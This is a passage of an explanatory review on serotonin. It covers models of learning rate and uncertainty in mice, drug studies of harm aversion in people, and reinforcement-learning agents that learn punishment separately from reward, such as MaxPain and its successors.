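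Grossman and colleagues offer a reason for an animal to change its learning rate. When outcomes are always variable, a single failure means little, so the animal should learn slowly. It should learn fast if reliable outcomes suddenly go wrong, because the world has probably changed. Their model keeps a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, which they call expected uncertainty. When a new error is larger than this average, the excess, called unexpected uncertainty, raises the learning rate.

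Suppose a spout gives water 90 percent of the time, and the mouse values it at 0.9. The error is 0.1 when water comes and 0.9 when it doesn't, which averages 0.18. The error after a failure is therefore 0.72 above average, and the mouse should learn a lot from it. If a spout gives water half the time, every error is 0.5, so the error after a failure is no larger than usual.

The researchers tested this with 48 mice that chose between two spouts whose chances of water kept changing. When a mouse's preferred spout dropped from a high chance of water to a low one and the other spout became the better choice, the mouse switched quickly. It took longer to switch when the preferred spout dropped from a medium chance to a low one. A model with a fixed learning rate could not reproduce this difference. Neither could a model based on average reward, like those that Daw and colleagues and later Wittmann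 and colleagues had used. The model that did reproduce it had to adjust only how fast the mice learned from outcomes that were worse than expected.

In the 2020 preprint of the study, 35 of 66 serotonin neurons changed their firing between trials in line with expected uncertainty. Their brief responses to outcomes also followed unexpected uncertainty. The researchers then used a drug to inhibit serotonin neurons in three mice genetically modified to respond to it. These mice adjusted to changes in the spouts much as the model did when its learning rate was fixed. The drug had no effect on four control mice. With so few animals, the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is causal evidence that serotonin neurons influence learning from disappointment. The worst outcome in the task was a missing drop of water, so learning from pain or injury might work differently.

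### Uncertainty or value?

Grossman and colleagues also recorded serotonin neurons in the simpler task, which had a smell but no choice. The activity of 28 of 41 neurons followed expected uncertainty, although there was no sign in the mice's licking that their learning rate varied. Harkin later used these recordings to support the prospective code, and Grossman and Cohen co-wrote the 2025 paper on that theory.

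Both theories can fit the recordings because their signals overlap. In the simplest model, the average error is 0.32 whether water comes on 20 percent or 80 percent of trials, so expected uncertainty should be the same at both levels even though value differs. But Grossman and colleagues fitted a more complicated model to the mice. When Harkin checked that model's estimates of expected uncertainty, they followed the recent rate of reward more closely than its variability in 26 of 28 sessions. In a typical session, the rate accounted for 82 percent of the variation in expected uncertainty and its variability for 8 percent.

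Harkin's analysis weakens the claim that serotonin neurons encode uncertainty, but it does not contradict the inhibition experiment, because the neurons could encode value and still affect how fast the mouse learns from failure.

### Learning and repetition in rats and people

A reanalysis published in 2023 tested whether serotonin changes learning rates in the same way in rats and people. In each experiment, one option was right on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent, until the odds swapped. Punishment was a short time-out for the rats and the word "WRONG" for the people. The researchers fitted models that included separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and "stickiness", the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome.

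| Treatment | Learning from reward | Learning from punishment | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, toxin that destroys serotonin fibres | Slower* | No change | Lower |
| Rats, single low dose of citalopram | Faster | No change | Lower |
| Rats, single high dose of citalopram | Slower* | No change | No change |
| Rats, seven days of citalopram | No change | Faster | Higher* |
| Rats, five more days at a higher dose | Faster | Faster | Higher* |
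| People, single dose of escitalopram | Slower | No change | Lower* |
| People, three to five weeks of escitalopram | No change | No change | No change |

An asterisk marks weaker evidence, where the 95 percent interval included no effect.

The learning rates do not form a clear pattern. The toxin and the low dose of citalopram both probably reduce serotonin signalling, but one slowed learning from reward and the other sped it up. Stickiness changed more consistently, falling after treatments that probably lower serotonin and showing signs of rising after repeated doses that probably raise it. This fits Lottem and colleagues' proposal that serotonin makes an animal persist in what it is doing. But the researchers note that tryptophan depletion in people seems to have the opposite effect on stickiness, and that in marmosets the effect of depletion depends on the brain region.

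The human results also show that a weaker tendency to repeat choices can easily be mistaken for greater sensitivity to punishment. After a single dose of escitalopram, people were more likely to change their choice after negative feedback. The model showed no change in how much they learned from punishment, but they learned more slowly from reward and were less inclined to repeat themselves. Someone with a strong habit of repeating will often stick with an option after one "WRONG". If the habit weakens, the same feedback is enough to make them switch, even though they have learned nothing more from it.

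### What the neurons encode and what serotonin does

The prospective code is a theory of what makes serotonin neurons fire. Doya's discount factor, the confidence model of waiting, behavioural inhibition and the learning rate are theories of how serotonin affects the cells that receive it, so the prospective code could be true alongside any of them. For example, if serotonin neurons encode value and other cells learn faster when serotonin is high, then serotonin neurons also control the learning rate.

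The prospective code competes with the uncertainty theory's account of firing and with the opponency theory's fast punishment signal, because it explains the response to air puffs without a punishment signal. It is more compatible with the opponency theory's slow signal, since in both theories serotonin rises when rewards are frequent.

Theories of serotonin's effects also compete with each other. Grossman and colleagues suggest that stimulation makes mice wait longer because it raises expected uncertainty. A waiting mouse learns from every moment without food, so it takes longer to give up if it learns more slowly. But Iigaya and colleagues found that stimulating serotonin neurons sped up learning, which should make a waiting mouse leave sooner. A single effect on the learning rate cannot explain both results, though opposite effects on two learning systems might.

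Harkin speculates about how the brain might use a value signal. One idea is that an animal follows a simple rule, continuing an action while value is rising and trying something else when it falls. Stimulation would imitate rising value, so the mouse would keep waiting or poking. Like other accounts of persistence, this rule has trouble explaining why stimulation did not increase lever pressing. Harkin also suggests that serotonin could help dopamine neurons compute their prediction error, which includes the change in value from one moment to the next. Dopamine neurons are among the main targets of the dorsal raphe nucleus.

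Serotonin may not carry the same information in every brain area. In *Activity in serotonergic axons in visuomotor areas of cortex*, serotonin fibres in the visual cortex responded more strongly to images, while those in area A24b responded more strongly when the animal started to move. The researchers could not rule out that changes in blood flow affected the measurements. Badripour and Kim (2026) conclude that the causal link between serotonin levels and behaviour remains unclear, even after the prospective code was proposed. They recommend building models that each cover one task and track serotonin from moment to moment.

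One experiment could test both what serotonin neurons encode and how their output affects learning. A mouse would choose between two spouts in three kinds of trial block. The better spout would always give one drop of water in the first, two drops half the time and nothing otherwise in the second, and always two drops in the third. The first two blocks have the same average reward but differ in uncertainty, while the first and third are equally certain but differ in value. If the neurons encode value, their firing between trials should be similar in the first two blocks and higher in the third. If they encode uncertainty, their firing in the second block should differ from that in the other two.

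The researchers would also activate the neurons on a random half of outcomes, at rates the neurons reach naturally. If serotonin raises the learning rate, the mouse should be more likely to return to a spout after a stimulated success and more likely to leave it after a stimulated failure. If serotonin instead makes the mouse more confident of reward or more persistent, the mouse should be more likely to return in both cases.

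## Does serotonin make people less willing to harm others?

The theories so far deal with outcomes for the learner, such as a drop of water, a shock or a puff of air. But a person who harms someone else may gain from it and feel none of the pain. Molly Crockett, who led the 2009 depletion experiment on punishment and slowing, has tested with several groups of colleagues whether serotonin affects choices about harming others.

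### Moral dilemmas and unfair offers

Psychologists often study attitudes to harm with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one worker. In another, the bystander can stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but people are much less likely to approve of the push.

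*Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports an experiment by Crockett's group that used both kinds of dilemma. According to NEJM Clinician, 24 healthy volunteers took part in the double-blind crossover study, each receiving every treatment at a different time. The treatments were citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine, a control drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline. Citalopram made people less likely to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, as in the push.

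The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects £2 out of £10 gives up £2 and costs the proposer £8. People typically reject offers below about 30 percent of the total. The volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram, and in an earlier experiment tryptophan depletion had made people reject more. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that changes in mood, in the ability to withhold a response or in how fair the offers seemed could not explain either result.

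These findings have explanations other than greater concern for the victim. The dilemmas asked whether a harmful act was permissible, so a person who simply recoiled from an unpleasant description would answer "no". Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment in which negative emotions made people more likely to say that harming one person to save many was impermissible, but also more likely to say that *not* harming that person was impermissible. Citalopram could have strengthened this kind of Pavlovian withdrawal, which Siegel and Crockett consider consistent with the results.

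The ultimatum game has a different problem, which is that citalopram may have reduced the wish to retaliate. *The Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making* (Crockett, 2014) describes a later experiment in which people still punished unfair players a lot when those players would never know they had been punished, so much of the punishment seemed to come from spite.

The philosopher John Harris objects to calling the effect a moral improvement. *Normal Human Variation* explains that the people on citalopram were less willing to endorse killing one person to save a greater number. An agent with a strong aversion to causing harm could likewise allow more harm to happen.

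### Paying to prevent pain

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) used real money and real pain instead of imaginary deaths. Two volunteers came to each session at staggered times and never saw each other. The researchers first set the electric shocks to a strength that each volunteer found mildly painful but tolerable. The volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The person choosing always received the money. The shocks went to that person in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Neither the stranger nor the experimenters could trace the choices to the person who made them.

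In the first study, 43 people took 30 milligrams of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. On placebo, people wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, a preference the researchers call hyperaltruism. Citalopram raised both prices:

| | Price per shock on placebo | Price per shock on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to oneself | 35p | 60p |
| Shocks to a stranger | 44p | 73p |

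Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The test statistics imply that harm aversion rose by about 0.6 standard deviations for oneself and 0.5 for the stranger.

Citalopram's effect was therefore not limited to harming others. In 2013, Siegel and Crockett had proposed that serotonin makes people place more value on what happens to others. That would explain why people on citalopram put a higher price on shocking a stranger, but not why they also put a higher price on shocking themselves. In 2015, Crockett and colleagues concluded instead that serotonin has a general effect on how people combine good and bad outcomes.

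A second study gave 43 people the dopamine-raising drug levodopa (L-DOPA) and 43 a placebo. Levodopa did not significantly change either price alone, but it removed the extra reluctance to hurt the stranger, who received about ten more shocks as a result. The two drugs' effects on this extra reluctance did not differ significantly in a direct comparison, so the evidence that only dopamine affects selfishness is weaker than the separate results suggest.

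### The choice model

The researchers estimated harm aversion by fitting a model to each person's choices. On every trial one option was the default, and the person could switch to the alternative by pressing a key within six seconds. In its simplest form, the model gives the value of switching as:

ΔV = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

Here Δm is the extra money in the alternative, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion, from 0 to 1. Each person has one κ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's.

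Suppose pressing the key brings 4 more units of money and 10 more shocks. For someone with a κ of 0.2, pressing it is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so they accept. For someone with a κ of 0.4, it is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so they refuse. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model turns these values into probabilities. With a sensitivity of 1 and no lapses of attention, the first person accepts 77 percent of the time and the second 17 percent. The model correctly predicted 84 percent of the choices in the citalopram study.

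A person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens at κ/(1 − κ) units of money per shock. That is 0.25 units for the first person and 0.67 for the second.

The full model adds a loss-aversion factor, λ (lambda), which multiplies any loss of money or increase in shocks. λ is 1 in the example. If λ is 2, the person with a κ of 0.2 refuses the offer too, because the shocks count double (3.2 − 4 = −0.8). That choice alone would make them look more averse to harm than they are.

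Reversing the default separates the two motives, because loss aversion favours whichever option is the default while harm aversion favours fewer shocks. When pressing the key gives up 4 units of money and removes 10 shocks, the lost money counts double. Switching is then worth −6.4 + 2 = −4.4, so the same person leaves the shocks in place. The trials were split evenly between the two defaults, and citalopram did not significantly change λ.

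### What the experiment ruled out

The reversed trials also test whether behavioural inhibition could explain citalopram's effect. If the drug only made people less inclined to press the key, they would have delivered fewer shocks when pressing added shocks, but more when pressing removed them. Crockett and colleagues report that a change in motor impulsivity could not explain the results. Unlike these trials, the trolley problem cannot separate reluctance to act from reluctance to harm, because both lead to the same answer. Citalopram also weakened people's normal tendency to decide faster when one option is clearly better, which the researchers interpret as greater caution.

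Pain perception is an unlikely explanation, since citalopram did not change people's pain thresholds. Mood is harder to rule out, because people on citalopram felt somewhat more feeble, troubled and incompetent, although none of these changes was significant once the researchers corrected for testing 16 feelings. The effects on harm aversion remained significant after adjusting for these three feelings, but only just (p = 0.047 for harm to oneself and 0.049 for harm to the stranger).

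Everyone on citalopram took the same dose, so lighter people received more per kilogram, and they showed a larger effect. This supports the idea that the drug caused the change, but body weight may also be related to how a person's serotonin system works before any drug.

### What it left open

κ measures only the balance between pain and money, so a higher κ could mean that people cared more about pain or less about money. If money matters half as much to someone and shocks matter as much as before, their price per shock doubles. Citalopram nearly doubled the price, and in some other studies SSRIs have lowered people's sensitivity to reward. In this model, someone who cared less about money would also choose less consistently, so the consistency of people's choices could in principle distinguish the two explanations.

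The role of serotonin itself is also uncertain, given the mixed effects of a single SSRI dose on serotonin levels.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the 2014 talk, Crockett warned that chemicals like serotonin have very small effects on behaviour, so many published studies are too small to detect them reliably and there are probably many false positives. Nearly doubling a price is a large effect, and it came from a comparison of fewer than 50 people per group.

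### Later drug studies

*Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* (Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) provides some support from a different task. The preregistered study gave 41 healthy volunteers either 20 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. The volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate share the points, but a player who defects against a cooperator takes them all. People on citalopram cooperated 20 percentage points more often, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 37. The opponent was a computer simulation and only points were at stake, so the result is more about cooperation than harm.

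Other drugs that act on serotonin have had less consistent effects. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* found that both drugs, like citalopram, reduced punishment in the game. But *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”*, a 2019 review, reports that neither drug changed people's answers to moral dilemmas. If the game and the dilemmas both measured an aversion to harming others, a drug that affected one should usually affect the other.

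Harsher judgements of harm are not specific to serotonin either. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013) found in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* that propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, also made volunteers judge harmful actions more harshly in dilemmas like those in the 2010 study.

Taking 5-HTP, which the body turns into serotonin, changed how people judged intentions. In *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial*, people who took it were harsher about someone who knowingly risked a bad outcome that never happened. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* found that lowering serotonin strengthened different moral emotions in people with different personalities.

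Siegel and Crockett describe Blair's theory that signs of distress trigger a withdrawal response that restrains aggression. They suggest that a similar mechanism operates when people imagine harming someone, which could explain why serotonin seems to inhibit both real and imagined harm. One brain-imaging result conflicts with this explanation. *A large-scale multimodal investigation of the interplay between the serotonergic system* reports brain scans of 153 people, 44 of them with depression, before and after an infusion of citalopram or a placebo. Citalopram reduced the response to fearful faces in brain regions that process fear, but the response should have grown if the drug makes people more sensitive to others' distress. However, brain activity is only indirect evidence about behaviour, and participants did not have to decide whether to hurt anyone while they were being scanned.

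### Representing harm and weighing it

In the same 2014 talk, Crockett describes a boy on a bicycle who tried to snatch Crockett's phone on a London street. The boy seemed to be thinking only about the phone, not about how its owner would feel. In the choice model, this is a failure to represent the harm, and raising κ would not stop such a thief. If the phone is worth 4 units to the thief, and the thief counts the owner's suffering as 0, taking it is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 with a κ of 0.4. It is still worth 0.4 with a κ of 0.9, and the value stays positive for any κ below 1. Raising κ would restrain a different thief, who knows exactly how upset the owner will be but has a κ of 0.

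The shock experiment tested only how people weigh other people's outcomes. The screen displayed the number of shocks, the volunteers had felt such shocks themselves, and the researchers excluded people who did not believe the stranger was real or did not find the shocks unpleasant. In the 2010 experiment, which gives a hint of what happens without these aids, citalopram had almost no effect on the moral judgements of people who scored low on an empathy questionnaire, perhaps because the drug had less of a reaction to strengthen. But with only 24 participants, each empathy group had about a dozen people. Siegel and Crockett left open whether serotonin changes empathy itself or how people weigh others' outcomes, though they thought early brain-imaging evidence favoured the latter.

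People on placebo gave up about 44p to spare a stranger one mild shock. An engineer could put such an exchange rate between gain and harm into an agent's reward as a penalty for each unit of harm. The volunteers saw every outcome in advance and had nothing to learn, so the experiment bears on what an agent's reward should include, not on how the agent should learn. The penalty would also work only if the agent could detect the harm, because Δs is always 0 for the robot that cannot register a worker's crushed hand.

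An agent that detects harm still has to measure it. The researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold so that the stranger's pain was comparable with the volunteer's, but most harms can't be matched this way. Crockett points out that economists and philosophers have not solved the problem of comparing one person's suffering with another's. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people respond to this uncertainty by erring on the side of caution, which might explain why volunteers demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Suppose that suffering grows with the square of felt intensity, and that a shock of strength 10 is equally likely to feel like 5 or 15 to the stranger. The expected suffering is then 125, the average of 25 and 225, compared with 100 if the shock certainly felt like 10. An agent could add a margin for uncertainty in the same way, with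 or without a counterpart to serotonin.

A fixed exchange rate also means that a large enough payment can outweigh any harm. With a κ of 0.4, any payment above 6.7 units outweighs 10 shocks. Some engineered agents instead have a limit on harm that no reward can override.

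## What changes when an agent learns punishment separately from reward?

The model of the shock experiment put money and pain on a single scale. Some engineers have instead built agents with one learner for reward and another for punishment, often citing the brain as inspiration. For these agents, harm means punishment to the agent itself, usually when a robot collides with a wall.

### Splitting the total

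Actions, like states, have values. An action's value, written Q, is calculated by assuming that the agent takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut that immediately scrapes a shelf, a punishment of −2, and reaches its goal two steps later, a reward of +10. With γ at 0.9, the shortcut is worth −2 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.1. If one learner tracks only reward and another only punishment, their values for the shortcut are 8.1 and −2, which still add up to 6.1.

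MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that this holds however many parts a designer splits the reward into:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and each w is the weight of one part of the reward. The proof uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and it requires every learner to evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor. Under those conditions, an agent that adds up separate estimates makes the same choices as an agent with one estimate, so a separate punishment learner does not make it more averse to harm.

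Splitting reward from punishment can make learning harder. MacGlashan and colleagues split the rewards in eight simulated control tasks, and their simplest version did worse than the same algorithm without the split. One cause was that the algorithm guards against overestimation by training two networks and using the lower estimate. Suppose one network estimates 8 for reward and −3 for punishment, a total of 5, and the other estimates 7 and −1, a total of 6. Taking the lower figure for each part gives 7 − 3 = 4, which is below both totals. Performance recovered when the researchers took both parts from the network with the lower total and also reduced conflicts between the updates for different parts.

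The main benefit they found was diagnosis. They left out each part of the reward in turn and measured its influence by how much the agent's chosen action changed. A large penalty that is the same for every action has no influence, so this measure could reveal that an agent predicts punishment accurately but never acts on the prediction.

### Learners that expect different futures

The estimates no longer add up to the correct total when the learners assume different policies. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step. If two Q-learners track different rewards, each assumes the agent will later take the actions that are best for that learner's reward, but the agent may be unable to follow both sets of actions.

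Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, give an example with two equally weighted kinds of juice. The best total is 3.5 after going left and 4.5 after going right. Two separate Q-learners produce a combined value of 5 for both directions, because each learner's value is based on the second step that is best for its own juice. The agent therefore chooses between left and right at random, even though right is better.

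The same error can keep an agent from going to any goal. Suppose a robot is one step from each of two goals, and reaching either one earns 1 and ends the task. If the robot stays put, each learner's estimate assumes that the robot will go to that learner's goal on the next step, so staying seems worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The robot stays, and faces the same choice at the next step. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen in a maze game with +1 for each piece of fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. With a separate learner for each possible fruit position and γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and moved only when a ghost came close.

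Laroche and colleagues also tried learners that assume the agent will act at random. These did not get stuck, but they overestimated danger, because a random walk near a ghost often ends badly. Such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge. In a third version, every learner assumed the policy that the whole agent follows. This version converges to the same optimum as an undivided agent if each learner can see the full state. Russell and Zimdars had already found in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that separate learners reach the overall optimum with Sarsa, which evaluates the policy the agent is actually following, but not with Q-learning.

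A separate punishment learner can therefore change an agent's behaviour if it assumes future actions that the agent does not plan to take. This is usually a flaw, but designers can also use it deliberately to make the agent cautious.

### MaxPain

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, introduced an algorithm called MaxPain that does this. Its reward learner assumes the best future actions, as in Q-learning, and its punishment learner assumes the worst:

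Reward target = r⁺ + γ × (highest Q⁺ in the next state)

Punishment target = r⁻ + γ × (lowest Q⁻ in the next state)

Here r⁺ is any reward the agent has just received, and r⁻ is any punishment, written as a negative number. The learners move their estimates towards these targets, and the agent chooses its action using a weighted mix of Q⁺ and Q⁻.

Suppose a robot can go right, to a room with one exit worth +1 and another that leads to a hazard worth −5. Or it can go left, to a room whose only exit is worth +0.8. With γ at 0.9 and a mix of 0.9 reward value and 0.1 punishment value, the two actions compare as follows:

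| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MaxPain's reward value | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| MaxPain's punishment value | −4.50 | 0 |
| MaxPain's mix | 0.36 | 0.648 |

Ordinary Q-learning moves right because it calculates the value of that move as if the robot will then take the good exit. Changing the hazard's value to −500 would not affect this calculation, so a larger penalty cannot replace the worst-case forecast here.

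Going right is the correct choice for a robot that never makes mistakes, but a robot that is still learning has to try actions at random. If it takes the wrong exit with probability p, going right is worth 0.9 × (1 − 6p), which falls below 0.72 once p is more than about 3 percent. Sarsa would learn this lower value from a single reward, because its estimates include the robot's mistakes. As the mistakes became rarer, Sarsa would switch to going right, while MaxPain would keep going left.

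Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, and in a version of the mountain car problem, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They report that MaxPain greatly improved early exploration and made it safer. This fits the example, since caution is most useful while the agent still makes many mistakes.

The drawback is that the punishment learner does not account for how easy a hazard is to avoid. A hazard worth −5 that the robot could reach only through five wrong moves in a row still has a punishment value of −2.95 at the starting point. The designer also has to choose the weights, and in the example the robot goes right again if the weight on reward is above about 0.96.

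*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes this kind of system as a punishment memory that greater rewards cannot erase. Greater rewards can still change the agent's choice, though, because MaxPain trades harm for reward at a fixed rate. If the good exit on the right were worth 10 instead of 1, the punishment value would still be −4.5, but the mix would rise to 7.65 and the robot would go right.

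### From grids to camera images

MaxPain stored its values in tables, which works only for small problems. In papers from 2018 and 2021, Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe developed Deep MaxPain, which replaced the tables with neural networks so that a robot could learn from camera images and laser distance measurements. Deep MaxPain also mixes policies instead of values. One policy seeks reward, and the other takes the actions with the mildest worst-case punishment.

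*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) later examined why the worst-case forecast helps, using a 9-by-9 maze in which hitting a wall brought a penalty of 0.1 and nothing brought a reward. A learner that assumed the best future actions gave every square a value of 0, since the agent can always avoid the walls. A learner that assumed the worst gave −1 to squares beside a wall, because the discounted penalties for hitting it forever add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Squares one step further away had a value of −0.9, and the safest squares had −0.81. The worst-case values therefore rise with distance from the walls, so the agent can reach safety by moving toward higher values.

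With no reward to pursue, an agent using these values eventually found two safe squares and stayed there for long periods.

Wang and Uchibe then developed soft Deep MaxPain, which allows forecasts between the best and worst cases:

forecast = (1/η) × log( average of e^(ηQ) over the available actions )

The designer sets η (eta). In the right-hand room of the earlier example, the two exits have punishment values of 0 and −5, so the forecast for the room is:

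| η | Forecast punishment |
|---|---|
| Plus infinity (best case) | 0 |
| 1 | −0.69 |
| 0 (plain average) | −2.50 |
| −1 | −4.31 |
| Minus infinity (worst case) | −5 |

Wang and Uchibe tested the algorithm on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. Over five runs of each method per maze, the soft versions generally beat the hard ones, with shorter paths and fewer collisions.

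Soft Q-learning, which has no separate punishment learner, was one of the best methods at avoiding collisions in two of the mazes. It applies the same formula to a single reward, with η set to 0. In the earlier example, if the robot averages over the two exits on the right, that room is worth (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. Going right is then worth −1.8, so the robot goes left. This suggests that much of the safety in these tests came from a less optimistic forecast, which an agent with one learner can also make.

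An agent with separate learners for punishment and reward can be pessimistic about punishment and optimistic about reward, which is hard to do with a single learner. If an agent with one learner assumed the worst about its whole reward, it would rarely learn a route to the goal, because the worst action at each step leads away from it.

An agent that learns punishment separately from reward can also use a different discount factor for each. In the 2024 tests, the divided agents used 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment, while the undivided ones used 0.9 for both. A goal worth 5 points that is 50 steps away has a present value of 3.0 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.03 with 0.9. Some of the divided agents' advantage in finding short paths may therefore have come from giving more weight to distant rewards.

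### Too few bad experiences

Deep learning agents usually store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. As an agent gets better at avoiding walls, it adds fewer collisions to the buffer, so a worst-case punishment learner has little relevant data.

Soft Deep MaxPain stores experiences in two buffers, one for the punishment learner and one for the reward learner. For each experience, it compares how likely the action would be under a policy that seeks punishment and under the policy that seeks reward. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the experience has an 80 percent chance of going into the punishment learner's buffer. Separate buffers mostly improved the results, but in the largest maze they led to shorter paths and more collisions than a single buffer.

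### Coupling the two policies

In all these algorithms, the reward and punishment learners develop independently, and the agent combines them only when it acts. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connect them during learning. Each policy serves as the other's prior, meaning a starting point that it pays a penalty for departing from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, divided by η. For the reward-seeking policy, the solution is:

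P(action) is proportional to prior(action) × e^(ηQ⁺(action))

The prior here is the pain-avoiding policy. Suppose it chooses left 90 percent of the time, and the reward values are again 0.72 for left and 0.90 for right. With η at 10, the reward-seeking policy goes left 60 percent of the time. Without the prior, it would go right 86 percent of the time. A smaller η gives the prior more influence. The policy goes left 79 percent of the time when η is 5, and almost always goes right when η is 100.

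The punishment learner, in turn, uses the reward-seeking policy as its prior, so its forecast gives more weight to hazards on routes the agent is likely to take. This reduces the problem of fearing hazards that are easy to avoid. Mahajan and Seymour also recommend a KL penalty, to make separately learned values combine correctly. But their learners share one default policy, whereas Wang and Uchibe's have different priors that keep changing, so the same guarantee may not apply.

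Early in training, the priors can be wrong and overconfident. In one grid-world test, Wang and Uchibe set η to 1000 and the punishment for hitting a wall to 0.1. If the action that leads into the wall has a reward value just 0.1 below the best action, the reward-seeking policy gives it a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. The punishment learner's formula gives the collision a weight of e¹⁰⁰, so the two cancel. The predicted punishment is then about −0.0007 instead of −0.1, and it hardly affects the predictions for neighbouring squares. The agent took shortcuts and gave too little weight to the walls.

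The remedy, called softening, blends the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. With four actions and a 30 percent blend, no action's probability can fall below 7.5 percent, and the forecast in the example returns to −0.097. Softening led to safer routes, and blends of 30 to 60 percent gave the best balance between short paths and few collisions. Separate replay buffers mattered most when the coupling was strong. Agents with one buffer or none then often reverted to risky shortcuts, while agents with two remained stable.

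### The robot tests

Wang and Uchibe then tested the coupled version on the simulated TurtleBot3 in the same kinds of maze, again with 5 points for reaching the goal, −0.5 for a collision and five runs per method. They compared it with soft Deep MaxPain, soft Q-learning and a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network.

All four methods learned to reach the goal. DQN had the longest paths and the most collisions. Soft Q-learning collided much less than DQN, but took longer routes than the divided agents. Soft Deep MaxPain found efficient paths, but its collision rate varied more in the three-room maze. The coupled version learned slightly more slowly at first, but then had competitive path lengths and a steadier collision rate. The paper reports collision rates and path lengths only in graphs, without exact numbers.

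Five runs in three small mazes are weak evidence for a difference in stability. Wang and Uchibe also chose η and the amount of softening for the coupled version by trying a range of values, but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. They had noted in 2024 that the ranking of the methods was sensitive to such settings.

The coupling is also very weak at the chosen settings, an η of 1000 and a 60 percent blend. If the robot had five actions, as in the 2024 tests, the prior could favour one action over another by at most 0.52 to 0.12. A difference in reward value of just 0.0015 would cancel that preference. Small effects can build up over many steps, but the improvement could also have come from other differences between the coupled version and soft Deep MaxPain, which used an η of 10,000.

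The tests also do not include a method with an explicit limit on harm, or an agent that learns reward and punishment together but has a larger collision penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ordinary agent should accept an immediate 0.5-point collision penalty if the collision shortens its route to the goal from fourteen steps to ten, because the goal's discounted value rises from 1.14 to 1.74. An engineer who did not want the agent to make that trade could raise the penalty.

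Two studies of undivided agents support this simpler approach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as permanent, with a penalty of C at every step, and proves that the best policy always takes safe actions if:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the longest delay between the point of no return and the failure. If rewards run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and H is ten steps, C must be more than 1.87. In the two-room example, an agent with such a penalty would still go right, but it would take the safe exit. The proof covers only the best policy, so the agent may still fail while learning.

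The agent in *ROSARL* (2023) estimated a suitable penalty as it learned. In a simulated navigation task, it failed far less often than the comparison methods, including two that learned under an explicit safety constraint, but it earned less reward.

### What the algorithms borrow from the brain

The papers on MaxPain and its successors cite evidence that the brain processes reward and punishment through separate pathways. But their equations contain no variable for serotonin, so the algorithms would work the same way even if serotonin had nothing to do with punishment. The one serotonin study that Wang and Uchibe cite in both papers, *Serotonin selectively modulates reward value in human decision-making*, is about reward.

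MaxPain also differs from opponency in its main innovation, which is to estimate punishment as if the agent will take the worst possible actions. The model of Daw and colleagues considered separate estimates for good and bad outcomes, but it did not estimate punishment this way. MaxPain's success in a maze is therefore not evidence for opponency, and the problems with opponency do not count against MaxPain.

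### Learning from failures or preventing them

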